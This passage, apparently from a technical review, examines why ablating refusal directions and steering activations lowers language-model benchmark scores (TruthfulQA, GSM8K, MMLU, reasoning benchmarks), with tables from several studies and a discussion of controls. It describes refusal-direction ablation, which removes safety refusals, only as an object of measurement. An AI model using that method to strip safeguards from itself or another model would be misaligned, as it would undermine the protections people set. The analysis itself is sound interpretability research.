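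Arditi and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA is closely related to refusal, because its categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. An intervention on refusal could therefore change a model's answers without removing any knowledge. Their example is the question "Why does the government lie about the truth that UFOs are alien ships?" The answer from the unaltered Llama 3 8B rejected the premise. The altered model's answer acknowledged that there was no definitive proof, but then listed reasons why a government might hide the truth. Both versions could produce the statement that proof was lacking, but their answers differed in how firmly they rejected the false premise.

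That example is a written answer, but the scores come from the multiple-choice version of the test. In that version, the program supplies the answers and compares the probabilities the model gives them. The model can't refuse, so a change in refusals can't lower the score directly. Perhaps the internal state that leads a model to refuse also makes it more likely to contradict a dubious claim, which would raise the probability of answers such as "There is no evidence for this."

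Scores by category would test the explanation. If it is right, the fall should be largest on conspiracies and stereotypes and small on topics such as nutrition. A fall of the same size in every category would suggest a more general loss of truthfulness.

### How much of the loss comes from the direction?

The same behaviour can cost more or less on TruthfulQA depending on which direction the researchers choose. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared the usual refusal direction with one that they optimized partly to leave the model's outputs on harmless prompts unchanged. They ablated each direction in seven chat models. The TruthfulQA scores, in per cent, were:

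| Model | No intervention | Usual direction | Optimized direction | Share of loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 | 45% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 | 61% |

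On average, the optimized direction reduced the drop in score by 40%. The other three benchmarks moved much less, falling by at most 2.6 points with the usual direction and 1.7 with the optimized one.

If the whole loss came from the change in refusal, two directions that changed refusal equally would cost the same. So part of it seems to come from the usual direction itself, which must also carry something that TruthfulQA depends on. Wollschläger and colleagues found that refusal isn't tied to one direction, so researchers have some freedom to pick one with fewer side effects. (The comparison does assume that both directions change the behaviour to a similar extent, since a weaker intervention would have smaller side effects anyway.)

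The remaining 60% of the loss is harder to interpret. Some of it may be unavoidable, because TruthfulQA measures something that changes whenever refusal does. Alternatively, a better direction might reduce it further. The smallest loss found so far is only an upper limit on the unavoidable part.

Arditi and colleagues left out the chat template, while Wollschläger and colleagues included it for TruthfulQA. Llama 3 8B, the only model both tested, lost 3.4 points without the template and 4.1 with it, so the missing template doesn't explain the fall.

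### Steering TruthfulQA on purpose

Raj's steering study gives more direct evidence that TruthfulQA measures behaviour. Raj took vectors built from other examples of hallucination and applied them without adjustment to 150 two-option TruthfulQA questions. In seven of eight conditions, the probability of the false answer moved in the intended direction by between 3.5 and 9.2 percentage points, and every confidence interval excluded zero. The exception was steering Qwen2.5 away from hallucination, which had no clear effect.

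In three of the four models, TruthfulQA scores rose when Raj steered one way and fell when he steered the other. A vector that simply disrupted the model's knowledge would usually lower the score in both directions.

A change in score after steering, whether up or down, isn't a sign that the model has gained or lost knowledge. A higher score may not even mean that the model is more truthful when it writes freely. Raj also had the models answer 24 open-ended prompts with and without steering, and a language model rated each reply for hallucination from 0 to 4. The average was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction. Steering away from hallucination made the models favour true answers on most of the multiple-choice tests, but it didn't make their own writing more accurate.

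### Why GSM8K can fall alone

Small errors compound over the steps of a GSM8K solution. Suppose that an intervention adds a probability e of a mistake at each step, and that any mistake ruins the answer. A problem with k steps that the model used to solve now comes out right with probability

(1 − e)ᵏ

With an error rate of e = 1% per step, the model loses 2.0% of its correct answers on two-step problems and 7.7% on eight-step problems. It loses only 1% on multiple-choice questions, where it makes a single prediction. A GSM8K score can therefore fall noticeably when nothing specific to arithmetic has changed.

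A small general loss of reliability may explain why Qwen 7B, one of the models that Arditi and colleagues tested, lost more on GSM8K than on MMLU. Its GSM8K score fell 6.3 points, from 48.1% to 41.8%, and its MMLU score fell 2.0 points, from 56.8% to 54.8%. The MMLU loss is 3.5% of the model's correct answers. If the model also failed an extra 3.5% of the time at each step of a four-step GSM8K problem, it would lose 13% of its correct answers there, which matches the actual loss. The match could be a coincidence, and the model's ARC score rose slightly, which counts against this explanation.

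The formula also assumes that models never recover from their mistakes. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) tests this by inserting wrong reasoning into models' work on maths problems. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, scored about 0.99 for robustness, where 1 is perfect. A smaller reasoning model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, scored between 0.92 and 0.97. If a model recovers from 95% of its mistakes, an error rate of 1% per step makes only 0.4% of eight-step answers wrong. However, those models were otherwise unaltered. A steering vector that stays in place throughout the solution might both cause more mistakes and weaken the model's ability to correct them.

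Raj kept the steering on while the model wrote. He had chosen each steering strength to keep losses on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag within 3 points, yet GSM8K accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 points over 56 conditions. The loss tended to be larger at higher doses (rank correlation 0.57). All the conditions used the same 64 problems. With so few problems, it is unsurprising that only 14 conditions showed a clear fall on their own. Because the conditions shared those problems, the average is also less certain than it would be with 56 independent results.

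### A stable MMLU score beside a falling GSM8K score

Zhang and colleagues report MMLU and GSM8K side by side for models that they steered towards relying on a supplied document. They steered with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any one token. SPARE, an existing method, changes a large set of features at once, while their own method changes only eight to ten in the results below. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

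| Model | Benchmark | No steering | Many features | Few features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | MMLU | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 38.2 | 33.1 | 35.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 64.4 | 64.3 | 64.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 40.9 | 37.8 | 37.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | MMLU | 69.6 | 68.9 | 69.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | GSM8K | 62.6 | 53.0 | 61.0 |

MMLU changes by at most 0.7 points, but GSM8K falls in every case, by up to 9.6. Each GSM8K score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so some of the smaller falls could be noise, but the fall of 9.6 is far too large to be.

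Zhang and colleagues steered only the last token of the prompt, so steady compounding doesn't explain these results well. On MMLU, the model predicts its answer letter from that token, so the steering could directly change the answer. On GSM8K, the model wrote its whole solution without further steering. The vector probably disturbed the start of the solution, and the effect carried over because later tokens draw on the steered token through attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens.

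The stable MMLU scores also depended on steering only one token. When Zhang and colleagues steered every token with the same many-feature method, MMLU fell to between 23% and 30%, about the score expected from guessing, and the models produced fragments of web addresses. They also tried the few-feature method with two sets of features in each of the three models. MMLU fell by 0.7 to 2.5 points in five of the six cases and by 9.4 points in the sixth, one of the two with Gemma.

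### Lost arithmetic or lost writing?

A fall on GSM8K may reflect damage to mathematics or to long answers in general, and the same model can show either, depending on the intervention. *Less is MoE* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen1.5-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, whose layers each contain many small networks and use only some of them for each token. The researchers ranked the about 1.35 million internal units in these networks by how sensitive the model's predictions on 128 GSM8K training problems were to each one, then switched off the top 12.

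In a separate experiment they removed a set of units, holding about 4% of the parameters, that had ranked low for all eight of their benchmarks. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Condition | Knowledge | Code | Mixed reasoning | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 59.8 | 28.6 | 30.7 | 13.0 | 35.9 |
| Top 12 units off | 56.7 | 10.7 | 23.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Low-ranked units removed | 61.1 | 28.5 | 31.2 | 8.7 | 31.2 |

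The knowledge column averages MMLU and two Chinese exam benchmarks.

Switching off the 12 units lowered the model's GSM8K score and also cut its code score by almost two-thirds. Solving a word problem and writing a program are different tasks, but both require a long answer. He and colleagues found that the model often echoed text or wrote nonsense, and that the ten GSM8K answers still marked correct only happened to contain the right digits. Someone who ran only MMLU and GSM8K would probably conclude that switching off the units had removed the model's arithmetic.

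A likely mechanism is a loss of attention to the first token of the text. Language models often direct much of their attention there, which helps keep generation stable. With the 12 units off, that attention fell by about 70% in the middle layers. Answering a multiple-choice question takes only one prediction, so this kind of instability can do much less damage there than in a written solution.

By contrast, removing the low-ranked units mainly lowered the math scores. GSM8K fell by 4.7 points, and MATH lost a third of its score. Knowledge, code and mixed reasoning were nearly fully preserved, which is how He and colleagues describe performance overall. Since the model still wrote code as well as before, a general problem with long answers is unlikely. This looks like a specific loss of mathematical ability, even though the units had seemed unimportant for every benchmark.

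### Finding the cause

The easiest first step is to rescore the saved outputs with a more lenient rule, which doesn't require running the model again. If the score recovers, the answer format caused the drop. Zhang and colleagues already used a flexible rule on GSM8K, so a format problem is less likely in their case, but still possible.

Counting unfinished answers also helps. In Raj's open-ended test, 12 of 288 prompts had at least one reply still running after 4,096 tokens, and all of those replies came from Llama 3.1. A GSM8K solution that runs on like this could reach the length limit before it gives a number, and the scoring program would mark it wrong, as if the model had made an arithmetic error.

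Multiple-choice tests may not produce a written answer to read. Researchers can instead score the same questions in a second way. If they first compared the model's probabilities for the answer letters, they can compare its probabilities for the full text of each answer. A drop that appears only with letters suggests that the intervention impaired the model's ability to match answers to letters rather than the knowledge being tested.

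Researchers can test whether a score fell because the benchmark measures a behaviour by asking questions that need the same kind of knowledge but don't trigger that behaviour. For TruthfulQA, they can use the ordinary trivia questions that Lin and colleagues made by changing a few words in each original question. If an altered model does worse on the originals but just as well on the trivia, it has probably kept its knowledge and become more likely to repeat misconceptions. If both scores fall, the damage is broader. If the intervention is a steering vector, researchers can also reverse it, as Raj did, and see whether the score moves the other way.

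A lost ability should show up on any test that requires it, whatever the format. If the GSM8K score falls, it can be compared with results on the mathematics subjects within MMLU, which require only a letter as an answer, and on a task with long answers but no arithmetic, such as summarizing an article. If the mathematics scores also fall but the summaries remain good, the model has probably lost some mathematical ability. If the summaries get worse but the mathematics scores hold, the model has trouble writing long answers.

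When neither comparison shows a clear change, a small loss that the other tests can't detect may be compounding over the steps of GSM8K's solutions. Researchers can check this by grouping the problems by the number of steps they require. If errors are compounding, the share of correct answers lost should rise with the number of steps, whereas a fault in reading the final number should affect short and long problems about equally.

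## What can make several benchmarks fall together?

Several benchmarks can fall together because they all depend on the direction that an intervention changes. They can also fall together because the change is too large, which can do harm in almost any direction, because steering acts on text it wasn't meant for, or because the intervention garbles the model's answers. Researchers often favour the first explanation, called *subspace overlap*. They argue that if arithmetic, exam knowledge and conversation all get worse, these otherwise unrelated abilities must share a subspace, and the altered direction must lie at least partly inside it. Algebra gives this argument some support when the change is small, but it also shows where the argument fails.

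### Small changes

Let δ be the change that an intervention makes to the residual stream, and let gᵢ be the gradient of the margin on question i, so that a small δ changes the margin by about gᵢ·δ. The answer flips only if this takes the margin past zero, so a small change matters only on borderline questions, where the right answer and the best wrong one score nearly the same. If a fraction f of the questions lies in each unit of margin around zero, accuracy changes by about

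f × (d·δ)

where d is the average gradient of the borderline questions. (The capability gradient averages over all the questions, including those whose answers are in no danger of changing.) If f is 0.2 and d·δ is −0.1, accuracy falls by 2 points.

Suppose that d is (0.5, 0.3) for an arithmetic test and (0.5, −0.3) for an exam. A change of (−0.2, 0) lowers the borderline margins by 0.1 on both tests. A change of (0, 0.2) raises them by 0.06 in arithmetic and lowers them by 0.06 on the exam. Both scores fall only if the change includes a big enough decrease in the first coordinate, where d is the same for both tests. Researchers have this pattern in mind when they infer a shared subspace.

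But two tests can also fall together when the abilities they measure don't overlap. If d is (0.5, 0) for arithmetic and (0, 0.5) for the exam, a change of (−0.2, −0.2) lowers both margins by 0.1 because it overlaps with each ability separately. A steering vector can easily be a mixture of this kind, since the examples used to compute it usually differ in more than one respect. So even for small changes, a joint fall is evidence about the vector, and only weak evidence that the abilities share a subspace.

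### Large changes

For larger changes, the margin needs a second term:

change in margin ≈ gᵢ·δ + ½ δᵀHᵢδ

The matrix Hᵢ contains the margin's second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes as the activation moves. Doubling δ doubles the first term but quadruples the second. Reversing δ changes the sign of only the first term.

The second term is probably negative in most directions for questions that the model answers correctly. Training fitted the later layers to the activations that the model normally produces, so moving far outside that range tends to make their output worse, whichever way the activation moves. That is an expectation and not a theorem. Suppose it holds, and the second term is −½‖δ‖² on both tests in the first example. The borderline margins then change like this:

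| Change δ | Length | Arithmetic | Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.2, 0) | 0.2 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| (0, 0.2) | 0.2 | +0.04 | −0.08 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | −1.4 | −2.6 |

When a change has length 0.2, its effect on the two tests depends on its direction. At length 2, scores on both tests fall in either direction, even along (1, 0), where the change of length 0.2 improved both.

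In a real model, the first-order term is tiny for a random direction. If the residual stream has 4,096 entries, a random unit vector typically has a component of only about 1/64 along any given gradient. When random vectors lower several benchmarks at once, the second-order term is therefore the more likely cause. That term varies with direction. If a steering vector points where the margins curve more sharply than average, it will do more harm than a random vector of the same length, even with no first-order effect.

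Accuracy can also fall under both δ and −δ without any curvature in the margins. A vector that raises the score of answer A makes the model miss some questions whose answer is B, C or D, and the reverse vector makes it miss some whose answer is A. A loss in both directions is therefore evidence against a simple first-order effect, but it doesn't show that individual margins curve.

### A dose sweep in eleven models

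The two terms grow at different rates, so researchers can learn something by measuring the loss at several doses and with the vector reversed. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, did this for vectors that represent moral concepts such as care, fairness and loyalty. They ran the same 2,000 MMLU questions on eleven models at doses from 0.1 to 0.4 in each direction. Up to a dose of 0.2, no model lost more than 2.25 points, and nine of the eleven lost less than 1. At 0.4, two models lost more than 4 points. The changes for four of the models, in percentage points, were:

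| Model | Unsteered score | Dose −0.4 | Dose −0.2 | Dose +0.2 | Dose +0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 56.4 | −4.65 | −1.85 | −2.25 | −4.35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 68.9 | −5.20 | −2.15 | +0.05 | −1.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 62.9 | −2.85 | −0.60 | −0.30 | −0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat | 70.4 | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.10 |

The average of the changes at +0.4 and −0.4 is the part that stays the same when the vector is reversed, and half their difference is the part that switches sign. For the Mistral model these are −4.5 and about 0.2 points, so almost all of the loss is independent of sign. For the Qwen base model they are −3.3 and 2.0 points, which suggests a sizeable first-order effect as well.

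The formula is only a rough guide at these doses. If the second-order term alone caused Mistral's sign-independent loss, the loss would be 16 times as large at a dose of 0.4 as at 0.1. It is less than six times as large, rising from 0.8 to 4.5 points.

The direction of the steering vector matters too. Yu and colleagues also steered the Llama chat model with a vector built from ten sparse autoencoder features for the same kind of concept. At a dose of 0.2, the model lost about 3.4 points whether they added or subtracted this vector, compared with 0.6 or less for the ordinary vector. They applied the two vectors at slightly different layers (16 and 14), which might account for some of the gap.

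They suggest that chat training makes models more robust to steering, since the chat models generally lost less than the base models. This is hard to judge because they steered the Qwen chat model at layer 3 and its base version at layer 18. They steered both versions of Llama 3.1 8B at the same layer and found the opposite pattern, where the base model lost at most 0.65 points and the chat model lost up to 2.85.

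The scores can't reveal damage to one of the eleven models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, because it scored 26.5% before any steering, about what guessing would earn. The base version scored 76.3% in another of the paper's tests, so the scoring method probably doesn't suit the chat version. Its steady score at every dose is therefore not evidence of robustness.

Since Yu and colleagues ran only MMLU, and read each answer from a single prediction, their sweep can't show whether other benchmarks would have fallen too. A sweep over a whole battery would be more informative. If every benchmark score holds steady until the dose is well above the amount needed to produce the intended behaviour, then the joint fall comes from too high a dose, and steering less would fix it.

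### Random directions of equal size

To measure how much of the loss any other vector would have caused, which a sweep doesn't show, researchers can add random vectors of the same length at the same layer and on the same tokens. If scores fall just as far with the random vectors, the size of the change is enough to explain the loss, but if they hardly move, something about the chosen direction matters. Researchers need several random vectors because some do more harm than others. With 20, a chosen vector that was no different from a random one would lower scores more than all of them only about once in 21 tries.

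Raj compared each of 109 steering settings with 20 random vectors of equal length and with 20 vectors built from the original pairs of examples, but with the "positive" and "negative" labels swapped at random. The label-swapped vectors are a more demanding comparison because they are made from differences between real texts, so they are more likely to lie in directions the model uses.

The real vectors moved the target behaviour by 0.124 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the control vectors hardly moved it, so the behavioural effect depends on the vector's direction. Raj's steering also lowered GSM8K by about 10 points on average and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 6.6% on Wikipedia articles. But Raj didn't measure capability loss under the control vectors, so random vectors of the same length might have caused just as much.

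Text prediction, like GSM8K, tended to get worse as the dose grew (rank correlation 0.82). That doesn't tell us which explanation is right, since a stronger push along a shared direction also does more harm. The missing comparison with random vectors would take a fair amount of computing. Running 20 of them for each of the 56 GSM8K conditions, on the same 64 problems, would mean generating 71,680 solutions.

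### Refusal and random directions on MMLU

Another study did measure capability under a random control. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, ran 1,000 MMLU questions on six models, then repeated them after ablating a refusal direction and after ablating random ones. The baseline accuracies, in per cent, and the changes from them, in percentage points, were:

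| Model | Baseline | Change, refusal direction | Change, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.4 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 64.8 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 74.7 | −2.1 | +0.1 |

Five of the six models stay within a point of the baseline under both ablations. For the sixth, Qwen3 32B, ablating the refusal direction lowers the score by 2.1 points, while ablating a random direction raises it by 0.1. If 10% of its answers flipped, the standard error of the 2.1-point drop would be 1 point, and the 95% interval for the change would run from about −4.1 to −0.1. Among six models, chance alone would produce at least one result that extreme about one time in five.

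The random ablations are also a weaker control than they appear, because ablation removes only what is already there. In a vector with 4,096 entries, a random direction accounts for 1/4,096 of the squared length on average, so ablating it removes a component about 1.6% as long as the vector. A direction that represents a concept may account for much more. Even if the loss in Qwen3 32B is real, it could come from removing a larger piece of the activation than the random ablations did.

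A fairer control would make a change of equal length on every token. If r is the real direction and u is a random unit vector, it would be

x' = x − u(r·x)

This subtracts a vector exactly as long as the piece that the real ablation removes, but in an unrelated direction.

### Matching on KL divergence

Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model's output by very different amounts. Researchers can match them on *KL divergence* instead, which measures how far the altered probabilities p′ have moved from the baseline probabilities p:

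KL = Σ p log(p / p′)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens and is zero if their probabilities haven't changed. If there are only two tokens, and their probabilities go from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09.

Raj scaled random vectors until their average divergence was within 10% of the real vector's. He measured divergence on 48 prompts about the six behaviours he wasn't steering, so the match reflects general disturbance rather than the intended effect. He found a suitable scale in about 95% of attempts overall, but in only 82% for Mistral. These vectors also hardly affected the target behaviour, and he didn't run the capability benchmarks with them either.

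Matching random vectors to the real one on KL divergence gives a narrower test of capability loss than matching them on length. If the real vector lowers the scores more than random vectors that disturb the output equally, its damage is concentrated on whatever the benchmarks test. Equal losses don't rule out overlap, because a vector that overlaps with many abilities may disturb the output a lot for its length, and the random vectors must then be longer to match it. Researchers testing for overlap therefore need the equal-length comparison first, and can use the KL-matched one to find out whether the extra harm is general or specific to the benchmarks.

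### Steering text that didn't need it

A vector of the right length can still do harm if it is applied to the wrong tokens. In April 2026, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* described a case in Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers told the model to conceal its mistakes, then steered it towards honesty in three ways. One method added the same vector to every token's activation. The other two first measured each token's activation along the honesty direction and left it unchanged if the value was above a threshold.

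Of the two selective methods, the target method moves all tokens below the threshold to the same point, far on the honest side. The mirror method pushes each of these tokens across the threshold in proportion to how far below it the token was. At the strength the researchers chose, the push is eight times that distance.

Suppose the threshold is 0 and the target is 10. The target method pushes a clearly dishonest token at −2 by 12, and the mirror method pushes it by 16. For a nearly neutral token at −0.1, the push is 10.1 with the target method and 0.8 with the mirror method.

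This matters because, in the Llama model, ordinary text reads close to the honesty threshold or below it. An exam question about anatomy can therefore receive nearly the same correction as an attempt to hide a mistake. The results were:

| Method | Honesty score (0–100) | MMLU, steering for honesty | MMLU, steering for compassion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Same vector everywhere | 75 | about 69% | about 75% |
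| Target method | 77 | 65.8% | 78.3% |
| Mirror method | 62 | 78.9% | 82.1% |

When steering towards honesty, the target method also lowered scores on MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations, and on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares the steered model's replies with the unsteered model's. These three falls alone don't show that honesty shares a subspace with knowledge and conversation, because the mirror method used the same direction, layer and threshold and lost only about 3 points on MMLU. In a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the target method steered towards honesty without lowering capabilities. Both results support the researchers' explanation that the damage came from steering neutral text.

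The comparison between the two methods isn't entirely fair, because the mirror method scored lower on honesty (62 against 77). Some of its advantage may come from weaker steering overall.

Overlap could still have contributed to the loss. The honesty vector lowered scores once it was applied to ordinary text, but a random vector of equal length on the same tokens might have lowered them less. To test this, researchers could record which benchmark tokens a method changes and by how much, then apply random changes of the same sizes to the same tokens. If the random changes lower the scores equally, the honesty direction isn't the cause. In either case, a threshold that leaves ordinary text unchanged would avoid most of the loss.

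### Damaged answers

An intervention can also lower several scores at once by disrupting something every test needs, such as writing fluent text or giving an answer in the expected form. When the researchers in the same study steered strongly towards compassion with one vector everywhere, replies grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, and MMLU accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing, so at least some of the answers were probably unusable.

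Repetition was a problem even at the strength chosen for general use. Over a long conversation, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18%. This repetition will affect scores on any benchmark that grades written replies, regardless of how much the model still knows.

The scoring rule can make such problems worse. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim let the model write up to four tokens and took the first A, B, C or D that appeared. Applied literally, this rule scores "Certainly, B" as C. A friendlier tone could then lower scores on every test that uses the rule, which would look like a broad loss of knowledge. Rescoring the saved answers with a more lenient rule would restore the scores.

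Raj already used a flexible rule to extract GSM8K answers, so strict extraction is unlikely to explain his 10-point average loss. But even a flexible rule can't extract a correct answer from gibberish or from a response that never gives one. A test scored from answer probabilities, such as ARC-Challenge, helps in those cases because it doesn't require the model to write. If scores fall on the tests that require written answers but hold on ARC-Challenge, the model probably has trouble writing. A drop on ARC-Challenge as well would mean that fluency isn't the whole explanation.

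### Three reasoning benchmarks

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025, revised 2026), Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi ablated a refusal direction in four reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. They ran three benchmarks: AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and BBEH Mini (a small set of very hard reasoning puzzles). Scores fell in all but two of the evaluations, typically by 5–30% of the original score. Yamaguchi et al. took this as a sign of "partial entanglement" between the refusal direction and general capability, which is the shared-subspace argument.

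The falls are probably not due to chance alone. If rises and falls were equally likely and the 12 evaluations were independent, at least ten would fall about 2% of the time. The size of each fall is less certain. For example, AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a model that solves 13 instead of 15 loses 13% of its score.

The benchmark comparison has two conditions, the original model and the ablated one. It doesn't include a random direction, so it can't show whether removing the refusal direction does more harm than removing another would. It also lacks a KL-matched direction, a range of doses and a second scoring of the answers. A range of doses would be easy to add, because researchers can remove a quarter or half of the component along a direction instead of all of it.

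There is some evidence of disrupted writing. On a separate set of prompts, Yamaguchi and colleagues counted chains of thought that didn't finish within the token limit. With the directions they used for the benchmarks, the share of unfinished chains rose in every model, from a range of 0.3–2.4% to 2.4–4.1%. These increases are too small to explain a 30% loss, but the benchmark problems may need much longer chains of thought, which would give the model more chances to go wrong. With a different refusal direction, 40% of GPT-OSS-20B's attempts didn't finish, and some of its chains of thought looped endlessly or turned into gibberish.

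The three benchmarks cover different subjects, but a reasoning model has to write a long, coherent chain of thought for all of them. An intervention that slightly weakens this skill would lower all three scores, even if it left the model's ability in mathematics and science intact. So the benchmarks also aren't unrelated in the way the shared-subspace argument requires.

The MMLU results from Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim are consistent with that. Qwen3 8B is in both studies, and its MMLU score rose from 69.4% to 70.1% after the ablation when it had to answer with only a letter. The two studies derived their refusal directions separately, so this is suggestive at best. A better test would run MMLU and the three reasoning benchmarks on the same ablated model, compare the scores with those after random changes of equal length, and count the unfinished answers on each benchmark. If the reasoning scores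 fell much further than under the random changes, and the model still finished its answers, partial entanglement would be the best explanation.

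## Does overlap between directions predict which capabilities are lost?

Overlap is at best a weak guide to which capabilities an intervention will damage. In Raj's steering study, the angle between two behaviours' vectors helped somewhat to predict whether steering one behaviour would raise or lower the other, but it predicted almost nothing about the size of the effect. Steering along one direction can also affect a behaviour whose direction is perpendicular to it, and a steering vector that overlaps with something valuable can sometimes still work after the overlapping part is removed. Most of this evidence concerns behaviours such as flattery and refusal rather than arithmetic or exam knowledge.

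### Cosines and principal angles

The usual measure of overlap between two directions is their cosine similarity, the dot product divided by both lengths:

cos θ = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity between u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Reversing v gives −0.96, and replacing v with (4, −3) gives 0. Doubling either vector does not change the similarity.

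A cosine that looks small may not be small for a language model. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in magnitude, so a cosine of 0.1, or an angle of 84 degrees, is about six times the typical value.

The overlap between two subspaces is measured by a set of *principal angles*. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors that are each perpendicular to the vector already chosen from their own subspace, and so on until the smaller subspace has no dimensions left. For example, the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) shares a line with the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), so the first angle is 0 degrees and its cosine is 1. The second angle has a cosine of 0.6, which is about 53 degrees. For larger subspaces, researchers build two matrices,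 A and B, whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace. The singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the principal angles.

*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) averages the squared cosines to get a single score, where 0 means the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 means that one contains the other. The two planes score (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68, barely above the average of 0.67 for random planes in three dimensions. An overlap score means little without comparison to this chance level, which is the dimension of the larger subspace divided by the dimension of the whole space. For two planes in 4,096 dimensions, it is about 0.0005.

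### Steering one behaviour and measuring another

Raj tested directly whether cosines predict side effects. He had a vector for each of seven behaviours, giving 42 ordered pairs of one behaviour to steer and another to measure. He ran every pair at a dose of 0.2 in four models and at seven depths, from a quarter to three quarters of the way through the layers, for 1,176 measurements. For each pair he compared the cosine between the two vectors with the *transfer*, the change in the probability that the model would choose answers showing the second behaviour.

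The rank correlation between the cosine and the transfer averaged 0.29 across the four models, ranging from 0.21 to 0.37. To see whether chance could explain it, Raj reassigned the seven behaviour labels in all 5,040 possible ways and recomputed the correlation each time. His p-value is 1 in 5,040, so no other assignment gave a correlation as high as the true one. The relationship is therefore probably real, but it accounts for only about 8% of the variation in ranks.

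When Raj dropped the signs and compared the size of the cosine with the size of the transfer, the correlation was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. A large cosine helped predict which way the second behaviour would move, but pairs with large cosines didn't tend to show larger effects than pairs with small ones.

One likely reason for the near-zero correlation is that some behaviours are easier to shift than others. If a model already picks the flattering answer 98% of the time, no vector can raise that by more than 2 percentage points, however well it is aligned with flattery. Cosine similarity is also symmetric, whereas steering flattery may affect hallucination far more than steering hallucination affects flattery. The average size of the transfer varied with depth, from about 0.036 at 42% of the way through the layers to between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths. This variation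 can't explain the near-zero correlation, though, because Raj computed the correlation separately at each depth before averaging.

The Feature Overlap Score drops the sign of the cosine between a steering vector and the capability gradient, but in Raj's data the sign was the informative part.

The experiment provides only indirect evidence about capabilities. All seven targets are behaviours, and each measurement is a choice between two answers. None of the 1,176 cosines involves a direction for arithmetic or science. Raj's study offers dose as a different predictor of capability loss. Within each of the four models, the rank correlation between dose and GSM8K loss was between 0.47 and 0.53. The study doesn't compare overlap and dose fairly, since Raj held the dose constant in the transfer experiment, but the correlation is a reason to check the dose before looking for a geometric explanation.

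### Behaviours shift more than reasoning

If behaviours interact more with each other than with reasoning, even Raj's modest correlation may overstate how well cosines would predict capability loss. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence of this stronger interaction in *SteeringSafety*. They steered three models (2 to 8 billion parameters) on harmfulness, hallucination or bias, using five methods, and used 17 datasets to measure everything they hadn't steered. Their *entanglement* score is the square root of the average squared change, so gains and losses don't cancel out.

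Social behaviours, such as flattery and trying to prolong a conversation, changed the most, together with moral and political judgements. In the Llama model, the highest entanglement for a category was over 10%, against around 5% in the other two. Reasoning, which they tested with GPQA and ARC-Challenge, stayed below 2% whatever the target was. (They put TruthfulQA in a separate category, with honesty.)

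The reasoning result is reassuring but limited. An entanglement of 2% over two tests is compatible with no change on one and a 2.8-point fall on the other, and some methods or models may have done worse than the averages show. Neither test requires a long written calculation, the kind of task on which steering has done much of its damage in other studies. In their standard procedure, Siu and colleagues also used KL divergence on ordinary instructions to screen candidate directions, which favours directions that have little effect on general abilities. The stable reasoning scores are therefore partly a result of this screening.

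Side effects also differed between models in ways that no one could have predicted from the concepts' names. Steering against hallucinations that contradict a provided text made the Gemma model's political answers more left-leaning and the Llama model's more right-leaning. A cosine measured in one model is therefore a poor predictor of side effects in another.

### Overlap or dose?

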